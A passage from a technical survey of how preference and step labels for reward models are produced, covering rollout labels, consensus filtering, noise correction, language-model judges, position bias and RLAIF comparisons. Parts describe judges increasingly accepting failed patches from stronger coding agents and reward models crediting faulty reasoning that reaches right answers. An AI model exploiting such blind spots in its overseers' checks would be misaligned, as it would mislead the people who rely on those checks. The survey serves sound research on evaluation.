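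A process reward model can learn from these labels as a classifier, without any pairs. To make a pair, a program needs two next steps that follow the same correct beginning. In the dice problem, the shared beginning might be "Two dice have 36 equally likely rolls". The chosen next step is "Four of them add up to 9", and the rejected one is "Three of them add up to 9". These steps differ only in the mistake, whereas two whole solutions would differ in many places, with nothing to mark which difference mattered.

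Step-DPO, a 2024 method, made this kind of pair well known. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains, it raises the probability of the correct next step and lowers the probability of the first incorrect one. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a problem x, a shared beginning p, a chosen step s_c and a rejected step s_r, the loss is

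loss = −ln σ( β · ln[π(s_c|x, p) / π₀(s_c|x, p)] − β · ln[π(s_r|x, p) / π₀(s_r|x, p)] )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The score of a step is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the step has become.

The labels for such pairs can come from several sources. According to the survey of reward models for reasoning by Liu and colleagues, Step-DPO relied on a stronger language model to tell good steps from bad ones, while other projects run a tree search and pair steps of high and low estimated value. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels each step using eight completions, in the style of Math-Shepherd. The survey also describes CausalFlow, a method for agents that changes a step in a failed attempt to find out whether that step caused the failure, then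 pairs the faulty step with a corrected one. Those pairs can train either a policy or a reward model.

### What eight rollouts can't distinguish

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer repairs the mistake in 10% of rollouts. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the hard label marks the wrong step as correct 57% of the time. Now suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer solves it in only 10% of rollouts. All eight again fail 43% of the time, and the label then marks the correct step as wrong.

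More rollouts reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

| Rollouts | Wrong step labelled correct | Correct step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% |
| 16 | 81% | 19% |
| 32 | 97% | 3% |

A stricter threshold doesn't help either. Requiring at least four of the eight rollouts to succeed would reject the wrong step almost every time, but it would reject the correct step just as often. The two steps have the same success rate, so no rule based on that rate alone can separate them.

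Sun and colleagues therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and label the step as correct if the ratio is above 0.5. Suppose the completer solves an easy problem 80% of the time from the start, and a wrong step cuts this to 10%. The ratio is 0.125, so the step is labelled as wrong. On a hard problem that the completer solves 10% of the time, a correct step that leaves the rate at 10% has a ratio of 1, so it is labelled as correct. The baseline has to be accurate, so they keep sampling from the bare problem until more than ten rollouts succeed.

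They labelled 50,000 steps this way and trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the reward model chose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its choice was correct 57.2% of the time. The same reward model scored 56.2% when trained on PRM800K and 48.8% when trained on Math-Shepherd's data. This is a strong result for such a small dataset, but the test checks only final answers, so it doesn't show how well the labels locate mistakes.

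Rollout labels can also favour a false step that leads to the right answer, and the ratio can't correct this. In the dice problem, solution 5 assumes nine equally likely totals, and most rollouts from that step will divide one by nine and reach the reference answer. The false step then has a success rate near 100%, though no rollout has corrected it. The fault comes from the answer check, so extra rollouts don't remove it.

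### Rollouts, a model judge and people compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much these errors matter by training reward models on four sets of labels. Two of the sets cover the same 860,000 solutions. For one, models from the Qwen2.5-Math family produced the labels by completing the solution eight times from each step. For the other, a language model with 72 billion parameters read each solution and judged its steps.

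They tested the resulting reward models on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A reward model must find that step or classify the whole solution as correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on fully correct solutions, so a model that accepts everything scores 0. The table gives F1 for the benchmark's four problem sets, from easiest to hardest. The last column shows how often each reward model chose a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven other tests.

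| Source of labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

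Rollout labels gave the best result on GSM8K, where a competent completer can usually finish the problem from a correct step. On the two olympiad-level sets, they did much worse than the judge's labels. The reward model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Training data that marked many correct steps on hard problems as wrong would explain these false alarms. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data, by contrast, accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions but found the mistake in only 7.4% of the faulty ones.

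Training on human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the least data, even though all the labels came from MATH problems. Some of that advantage may come from the solutions rather than the labels, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with convincing mistakes.

The order reversed in best-of-8 selection. The reward model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts scored highest, followed by the one trained on the judge's labels and then the one trained on human labels. The three scores were within a point of each other, and all were below majority voting's 66.2%. At least one of the eight solutions had the right answer 74.7% of the time.

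The reversal arises largely because best-of-8 checks only final answers, and solutions often reach the right answer through a faulty step. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contain a faulty step. A reward model that detects the faulty step gives such a solution a low score and may pick one with a wrong answer instead. A model trained on rollouts learns to predict the final answer, so it tends not to penalize the faulty step, and best-of-8 counts its choice as correct. On ProcessBench's right-answer solutions with faulty steps, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, and one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time.

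Some process reward models seem to end up scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. Four of the published models that the Qwen team examined gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

How step scores are combined also affects the comparison. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. Rollout-based scores instead all estimate the chance of success at the end, so multiplying them counts the same event several times. The Qwen team found that the last step's score works best for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum works better for those trained on human or judge labels. The best-of-8 scores in the table all use the product, which probably puts the rollout-trained models at a disadvantage.

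### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods in what they call consensus filtering. The filter keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first mistake at the same step, or if both find no mistake.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, with less training data. The filter did not reduce the labelling work, because the team had to run the completers on every solution, including the 60% they discarded.

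Requiring the two methods to agree removes a wrong label only when they don't make the same mistake. If a false step leads to the right answer and the judge also accepts it, it stays in the data labelled as correct. This filter probably also discards many solutions to the hardest problems, where rollouts are least reliable.

For the models it released, the team filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. A soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the reward model has to learn, and noise in the unfiltered data had hidden this effect. The team also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before counting a step as correct. Results got worse as the required number rose, which suggests that rejecting correct steps did more harm than accepting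 wrong steps that the rollouts had repaired.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge | 61.2 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – |

Both released models beat majority voting, and the smaller one located mistakes better than the much larger judge that helped label its training data. Neither matched o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on the filtered data, was still the strongest overall in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), though the paper's own method scored 4.2 points higher on MATH.

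### Correcting noisy labels instead of discarding them

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared rollout labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. Across seven completers, hard labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, well below the 86% that Math-Shepherd had found on easier problems. Using a bigger completer didn't help, as a model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, less than a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Stronger models reach the right answer more often from correct steps, but they also recover more often from wrong steps, which are then labelled correct.

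Their first correction accounts for those repairs. A language model reads each successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the completer and on which of two judges read the rollouts.

The second correction happens during training and mainly targets correct steps that the rollouts marked as wrong. Xie and colleagues train a reward model, use it to score the training steps, and replace a label with the score if the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain, repeating the process three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.8 replaces a label of 0, but a score of 0.85 leaves a label of 1 unchanged.

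They applied both corrections to 128,000 solutions with about a million steps in total. The table compares the resulting models, all with seven billion parameters, and also includes the Qwen team's filtered model. The two middle columns give accuracy on the hardest ProcessBench set.

| Training labels | Average F1 | Omni-MATH mistakes found | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
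| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 12.9 | 54.6 | 71.5 |
| Repaired rollouts counted as failures | 44.3 | 20.8 | 55.7 | 74.7 |
| Labels also revised during training | 57.4 | 32.9 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 76.1 |

The corrections nearly doubled F1, but the fully corrected model still scored 16 points below the Qwen team's. Xie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the amount of data, since the Qwen team trained on about 1.5 million examples and the scores of Xie and colleagues' model were still rising as they added more. The Omni-MATH results suggest that the model's tendency to reject correct solutions also contributes. The share of mistakes found rose by 20 points, while the share of correct solutions accepted rose by only about seven. After both corrections, the model still wrongly reported mistakes in more than a third of the correct solutions to the hardest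 problems.

The second correction also rests on a doubtful assumption. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains after the first correction, so when a label and the model strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong. But about three in ten labels still differed from human judgments at that stage. A model trained on those labels could learn a systematic error and then reinforce it in the next round. The rising F1 shows that this effect didn't outweigh the benefit of the corrections here.

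In two examples, the corrections made the model's scores more accurate. A correct conversion of 212 from base 3 to 23 scored 40.3 out of 100 with a plain rollout-trained model and 89.1 with the corrected model. A step in another solution that treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, scored 88.9 with the plain model and 35.8 with the corrected one.

*SCAN* (2025) had earlier tried to clean rollout labels without a separate judge. It uses a confidence measure to locate the noise and a training method that tolerates some of it. Xie and colleagues note that SCAN takes all its rollouts from one fixed model, so its labels still depend on that model's strengths.

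### Long reasoning that corrects itself

Newer reasoning models often abandon a failed approach and start again, sometimes several times in one answer. This makes rollout labels even less reliable, because a completer that is good at correcting mistakes can recover from almost any step, so almost every step is labelled correct. The binary search also becomes unreliable, because a solution can go from right to wrong and back again.

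PRM800K and most later datasets stop at the first mistake, so they leave out everything after it, including any step that identifies the mistake. A reward model trained on this data gets few examples of useful recovery, and it may give a low score to a solution that corrects an early mistake.

Xie and colleagues' check for repairs partly solves this problem, since it keeps a mistaken step from counting as correct just because a later step fixes it. They tested it only with completers from the Qwen2.5 families, which write fairly short solutions, so the evidence doesn't show how well it would work on answers with dozens of false starts.

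Measuring the change in success rate from one step to the next may suit such answers better. A false start would lower the rate and get a low label, while the step that abandons it would raise the rate again and get a high one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by this kind of relative progress, though for a coding task. If the previous step's success rate was zero, there is nothing to compare with, so the method instead requires at least half of the rollouts to succeed.

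### Training without step labels

PRIME (2025) uses reference answers but no rollouts. It gives each step the score β · ln(π/π₀), which also appears in the DPO loss. Here π is the step's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen reference model. The step scores add up to a score for the whole solution. The model is trained only to make this total predict whether the final answer is correct, so it learns to score steps without step labels.

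They take little compute but are not very accurate. The Qwen team tested two published models of this kind, both named EurusPRM, which scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's published model. In best-of-8 selection, the two EurusPRM models averaged 61.6% and 62.0%, below all the models in the Qwen team's comparison of labelling methods.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dropped the reference answers as well. They put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and use the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to those signs. Suppose that, after the three steps of a solution, the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Each possible position of the first mistake then has its own probability:

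| First mistake | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.16 |

Step 2 is the most likely place. The method puts several marked solutions in the same prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and adds up the log probabilities to get a joint score. Reinforcement learning then trains a reward model to propose the positions with the highest joint score. At first, this score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same position marked, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction.

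They trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. Compared with the same language model judging one solution at a time, F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the Omni-MATH part. The average across all four parts was 48.4, better than the Qwen team's plain rollout labels but worse than their smaller model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

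In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1%, and the same model trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model can be useful without locating mistakes precisely, and they report that their model was also more robust as a reward in reinforcement learning. The best-of-8 result gives only limited support for their conclusion, because all ten reward models compared, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The test therefore barely distinguished good step labels from poor ones.

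*ScalePRM* (2025) also aims to work without reference answers. It has a model verify each solution repeatedly, which is a form of labelling by a model judge.

### Outside mathematics

Rollout labels need an outcome that a program can check, so they transfer most easily to code. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* uses them to train a reward model for the reasoning that leads to a test case. When people inspected 450 step labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%. Xie and colleagues found far more disagreement in mathematics, but the inspectors here were reviewing existing labels rather than making their own, which tends to raise agreement.

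In subjects without a reliable way to check answers, projects have used language models as judges to label the steps. VersaPRM (2025) trained on synthetic solutions labelled this way, in subjects such as law and biology. PRO-Step (2026) did something similar for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents before it answers. People who checked 50 of its solutions agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels.

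In a second check, with a more capable language model, agreement varied widely between kinds of step. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information. *PRO-Step* notes that intermediate reasoning made up only a tenth of the steps checked. Nearly every step in mathematics is intermediate reasoning, but a line of algebra is usually right or wrong, so judging it is less subjective than judging whether a thought is useful.

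Agents pose the same difficulty, because a single action, such as opening a file, is rarely correct or incorrect on its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models for agents have to estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes. The paper replaces the learned model with programs that check whether each step's output has the required form. These checks need no labels and give the same result every time, but they apply only to steps whose requirements someone has written as code.

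## Labels from a language model acting as judge

A language model can label a pair of answers by reading only the task and the answers. Tests, answer checks and rollouts also require something to compare an answer with, so a model judge is the most widely applicable source of synthetic labels. However, it can be wrong about either answer.

### From a prompt to a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of summaries and chat, describes a simple version of the procedure. The prompt starts with instructions, which can include the criteria for a good answer, and sometimes a few worked examples. The task and two answers, numbered 1 and 2, follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". The judge's next token should be 1 or 2. Lee and colleagues rescale the probabilities of these two tokens to add up to 1, much as SWE-RM does with YES and NO.

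The result, q, is the judge's probability that the first answer is better. It can serve as a soft label in a small extension of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −[q · ln σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − q) · ln σ(r₂ − r₁)]

With q = 1 this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the first answer's score rises further above the second's. With q = 0.8 the loss is lowest when the first answer scores ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher, so training stops widening the gap there. A judge can also write its verdict in words, which a program turns into a plain label of 1 or 2.

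The judge can score each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs. This takes far fewer judgments for large groups, since sixteen answers need 16 scores but make 120 pairs. The drawback is that scores can tie. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to score programs from 1 to 5. The programs came in pairs, with one that passed every test and one that failed at least one. QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba model, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored it lower in 7% and gave both the same score in 47%. When it compared the programs directly, with no ties allowed, it was right 77% of the time.

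If tied pairs are discarded, QwQ-32B would be right on 86% of the rest. But the ties are probably the pairs with the subtlest differences, which a reward model most needs to learn. Discarding ties also doesn't make a poor judge reliable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher in 31% of pairs and the right one higher in 21%. For summaries and chat, Lee and colleagues used a finer score that would avoid most ties. They averaged the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so a 50% probability for both 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

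Detailed criteria and written reasoning made little difference in the Google study. Spelling out what makes a good summary raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4%, but a similar change slightly lowered agreement on helpfulness. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing added about one point on each task. Reasoning seems to matter much more for code. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 65.6% across the three kinds of task in CodeJudgeBench, while a specially trained 70-billion-parameter judge that reasons only briefly averaged 56.4%.

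The judge's verdict also depends on how much of the answer it is given. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 judges and found an average accuracy of 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with the code alone and 69.3% with the code without comments. The most accurate judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did slightly better with the code alone than with the full response.

### Repeated sampling and votes

A judge can assess the same pair several times, and the share of votes for an answer can replace q. For example, four votes out of five give a soft label of 0.8. A project can also keep only the pairs with unanimous verdicts. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't correct a misunderstanding repeated in every sample. In the Google study, averaging 16 samples lowered agreement with human labels from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Agreement fell as Lee and colleagues sampled the reasoning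 more randomly, so the individual samples were probably worse than the single most likely one. Ospanov and colleagues, by contrast, sampled olympiad grades with very little randomness, and a majority vote of 16 did about 5% better than a single grade.

Votes from different models can help more if the models make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The majority is no better than a single judge when all three misread the question in the same way.

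### Position bias and asking twice

Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time, on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the other two nearly always chose the second. On code, Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%.

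The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers. Suppose three judges compare the two median functions from the first section, where A is correct and B fails on lists of even length.

| Judge | Probability for A, shown first | Probability for A, shown second | Average | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | A both times |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Contradictory |
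| Z | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | B both times |

All three judges lean towards whichever function comes first. Judge X chooses A in both orders, so the pair gets a confident and correct label. Judge Y's choice depends on the order. A project can drop the pair, or average the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and keep it with a soft label of 0.55. Judge Z chooses the wrong function in both orders, so swapping the order can't reveal its mistake. It may be taking the median of an even-length list to be one of the two middle values.

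Averaging conflicting labels makes sense for summaries, since two summaries may be about equally good. For code and mathematics, dropping the pair is usually safer, because if one function works and the other doesn't, a label of 0.55 teaches the reward model to score them almost the same. However, dropping pairs makes the dataset smaller and leaves fewer hard cases.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how contradictions are counted. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders on 60% of pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders on 10%, and contradicts itself on 30%. Its accuracy is 60% if contradictions count as errors, 75% if accuracy is averaged over the two orders, and 86% on the remaining pairs if contradictions are dropped.

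### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a judge's labels could replace human ones in training. They trained one reward model on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model and another on human labels for the same kind of data, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. People compared answers without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named.

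| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated 88% of the model's replies harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either.

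Reward models trained on AI labels matched human preferences on held-out pairs less often than those trained on human labels (74.2% versus 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% versus 76.0% on helpfulness), yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well. Agreement with people on a fixed set of pairs therefore imperfectly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training.

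Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's 1-to-10 score directly as the reward, without a reward model. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model trains on answers from the starting policy and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. However, the judge must then score every answer generated during training, whereas building a preference dataset requires running it only once per pair.

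Labelling a pair of summaries cost an estimated $0.06 with a model, using GPT-4's 2023 prices and asking in both orders, and $0.67 with a person, using Google Cloud's labelling rates. The ratio may differ for code. Developers in the earlier study of code preferences cost about $6.10 per pair, but a judge that reasons at length about a program writes far more than the 61 tokens of explanation assumed in the estimate for summaries.

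None of the three tasks has a correct answer, so the study provides little evidence on whether a judge can replace people who check mathematics or code. The 2023 result still has an outsized influence on the literature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites it for the view that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. In the Qwen team's later comparison of step labels in mathematics, human labels worked better than a judge's for locating mistakes but not for choosing final answers.

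### Accuracy on mathematics and code

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of answers, one known to be right and the other wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they have the same style and the judge can't rely on recognizing the writer. Of the 350 pairs, 56 are in mathematics and 42 in coding.

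Each judge compares every pair in both orders and fails a pair if its two verdicts disagree. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. The judges in the table wrote their own answer before comparing the two candidates. The figures are percentages.

| Judge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1 | 64.3 |
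| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 87.5 | 100.0 |

Tan and colleagues added the last two models after the benchmark's release. The benchmark has only 42 coding pairs, so each pair changes a model's coding score by more than two points, but the gap between the models that reason at length and the others is too large to be due to chance. ChatEval, in which several models debate before giving a verdict, scored just 44.6% in mathematics and 31.0% in coding.

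By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding problems. Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench to be harder, using programs from stronger models, whose mistakes are subtler. Its 5,352 pairs cover new programs, repairs to faulty ones, and unit tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 82.0% of program pairs, 84.9% of repair pairs and 79.5% of test pairs, averaged over both orders of presenting the answers. AceCoder's 32B reward model scored 57.8%, 51.5% and 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

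Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of its own. Stronger coding models tend to fail only on harder problems, which probably explains part of this difference.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Several judge models assessed patches for 250 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified without running the code, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between capability and the rate of false acceptance averaged 0.94. The judges also became worse overall at separating working patches from failed ones. Nobody has yet reviewed the false acceptances by hand, so some may be sound patches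 that the tests wrongly rejected.

This is a problem for anyone who checks a judge once and keeps using it while the policy improves. When Li tried to correct the judges' verdicts using error rates measured on the previous version of an agent, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured again on answers from the current policy. In the same study, showing judges the agent's closing message had no detectable effect on false acceptance, although R2E-Gym had found that trained verifiers relied heavily on such comments.

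### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge that can't work out the correct answer has to rely mostly on how convincing each candidate looks. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompted judge's accuracy closely follows the model's own ability to solve problems, especially in mathematics and coding. Results from JudgeBench also show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of all the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers, but on only 44.8% of pairs made from its own, which by design come from questions it sometimes gets wrong.

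Tan and colleagues also had models solve the JudgeBench questions from scratch.

| Model | Mathematics solved | Mathematics judged | Coding solved | Coding judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

In mathematics, the models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, perhaps because a single bad step is enough to rule out a solution. In coding they were worse at judging. A model can solve a programming problem using any method it knows, but to judge a program it has to trace someone else's method through cases it may not have considered. The comparison slightly disadvantages judging, because the models had to be right twice when they judged.

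Having the judge write its own answer first raised GPT-4o's score from 66.1% to 75.0% in mathematics but lowered it by one pair in coding. But if the judge's own answer is wrong, the judge may favour the candidate that makes the same mistake.

A trusted reference solution removes that risk. Ospanov and colleagues tested how it affects grading on the 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors described in the first section. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a grade by the square of its distance from the expert's. Two experts reached 0.76, while the best of 14 models reached 0.53 without a reference. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, agreement rose by 0.06 on average, but every model stayed below 0.70. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference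 solution. The planted errors probably make a reference more useful than usual, since each faulty proof is an altered copy of the reference rather than a different approach.

Most of the models below also gave grades that were too high. The bias columns show how far each model's average grade was above or below the experts', on a scale from 0 to 7. All four models had the reference and the marking scheme.

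| Model | Kappa, majority of 16 | Bias | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

MABGrader is Ospanov and colleagues' own method. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. Acting as judge, it then rates how fair one justification is, picking the grade with the highest value of

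μ + c · √(2 ln t / N)

where μ is the grade's average rating so far, N is the number of times the model has rated it, t is the round and c is a constant. The second term favours grades with few ratings. After rating each grade once, the model spends the remaining eight of its 16 rounds on those that look promising or uncertain. Defending a low grade forces it to look for faults, which may be why the method corrected most of the generosity.

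Problems in research mathematics usually have no reference for a judge to compare against. *LemmaBench* (2026) had models prove lemmas taken from recent papers and other models judge the proofs. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a judge had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote them. The judges also rejected some proofs over imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

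For code, running the programs can partly replace a reference solution. If the judge runs two median functions on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets 2.5 from one and 2 from the other, it only has to decide which number is the median, though it still has to think of testing an even-length list. Execution output helped most judges in BigCodeArena, but they were predicting users' votes, so the result doesn't show how much running code improves judgments of correctness.

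### Why Nemotron-4's developers switched to a reward model

A trained reward model can also label preference data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using both methods. For early versions of its preference data, the team prompted a language model to compare two answers in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. Later versions used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples. It scored each answer separately, so the order of the answers could not affect the result.

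The team switched because of results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. On its "Chat-Hard" pairs, where the better answer is hard to tell from the worse one, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%, barely better than guessing. NVIDIA considered this category the most relevant to ranking similar answers. The report doesn't name the judge, and a stronger one would have narrowed the gap, since one version of GPT-4 scored 75.4% on the same pairs.

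The reward model also beat that version of GPT-4 on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, by 93.7% to 82.7%. But those pairs are fairly easy, and trained reward models have done less well on harder ones. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%. Scores in mathematics were much higher, from 64.3% to 83.9%.

Where NVIDIA had a more reliable check, it used that instead of the judge or the reward model. It used known answers to identify correct responses to problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and a program to check whether responses followed instructions such as a required format.

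## Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring

A generative reward model is trained to read a task and two answers, write an assessment of them and end with a verdict. Some versions assess one answer at a time and end with a score. A prompted judge can also explain its verdict, but it has no special training in judging. The reward model that NVIDIA chose over a prompted judge has that training but outputs only a number.

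A model that outputs only a number, known as a scalar reward model, can learn from labelled pairs alone. A generative one usually needs assessments to imitate as well. If s is the task with its two answers, z is the assessment and l is the label, the loss is

loss = −ln P(z | s) − ln P(l | s, z)

For the two median functions, the assessment z might include the observation that B returns a single element for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. The label is one token and the assessment can be hundreds, so training mostly teaches the model to imitate the assessment. If the assessment is vague or wrong, the model learns to write vague or wrong assessments, even when the label is right.

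People seldom write down their reasons when they label pairs, so models write most of the reasoning text. One method collects assessments whose verdicts match the known labels and fine-tunes the reward model on them. The other uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, without constraining the reasoning.

### Fine-tuning on assessments with the right verdict

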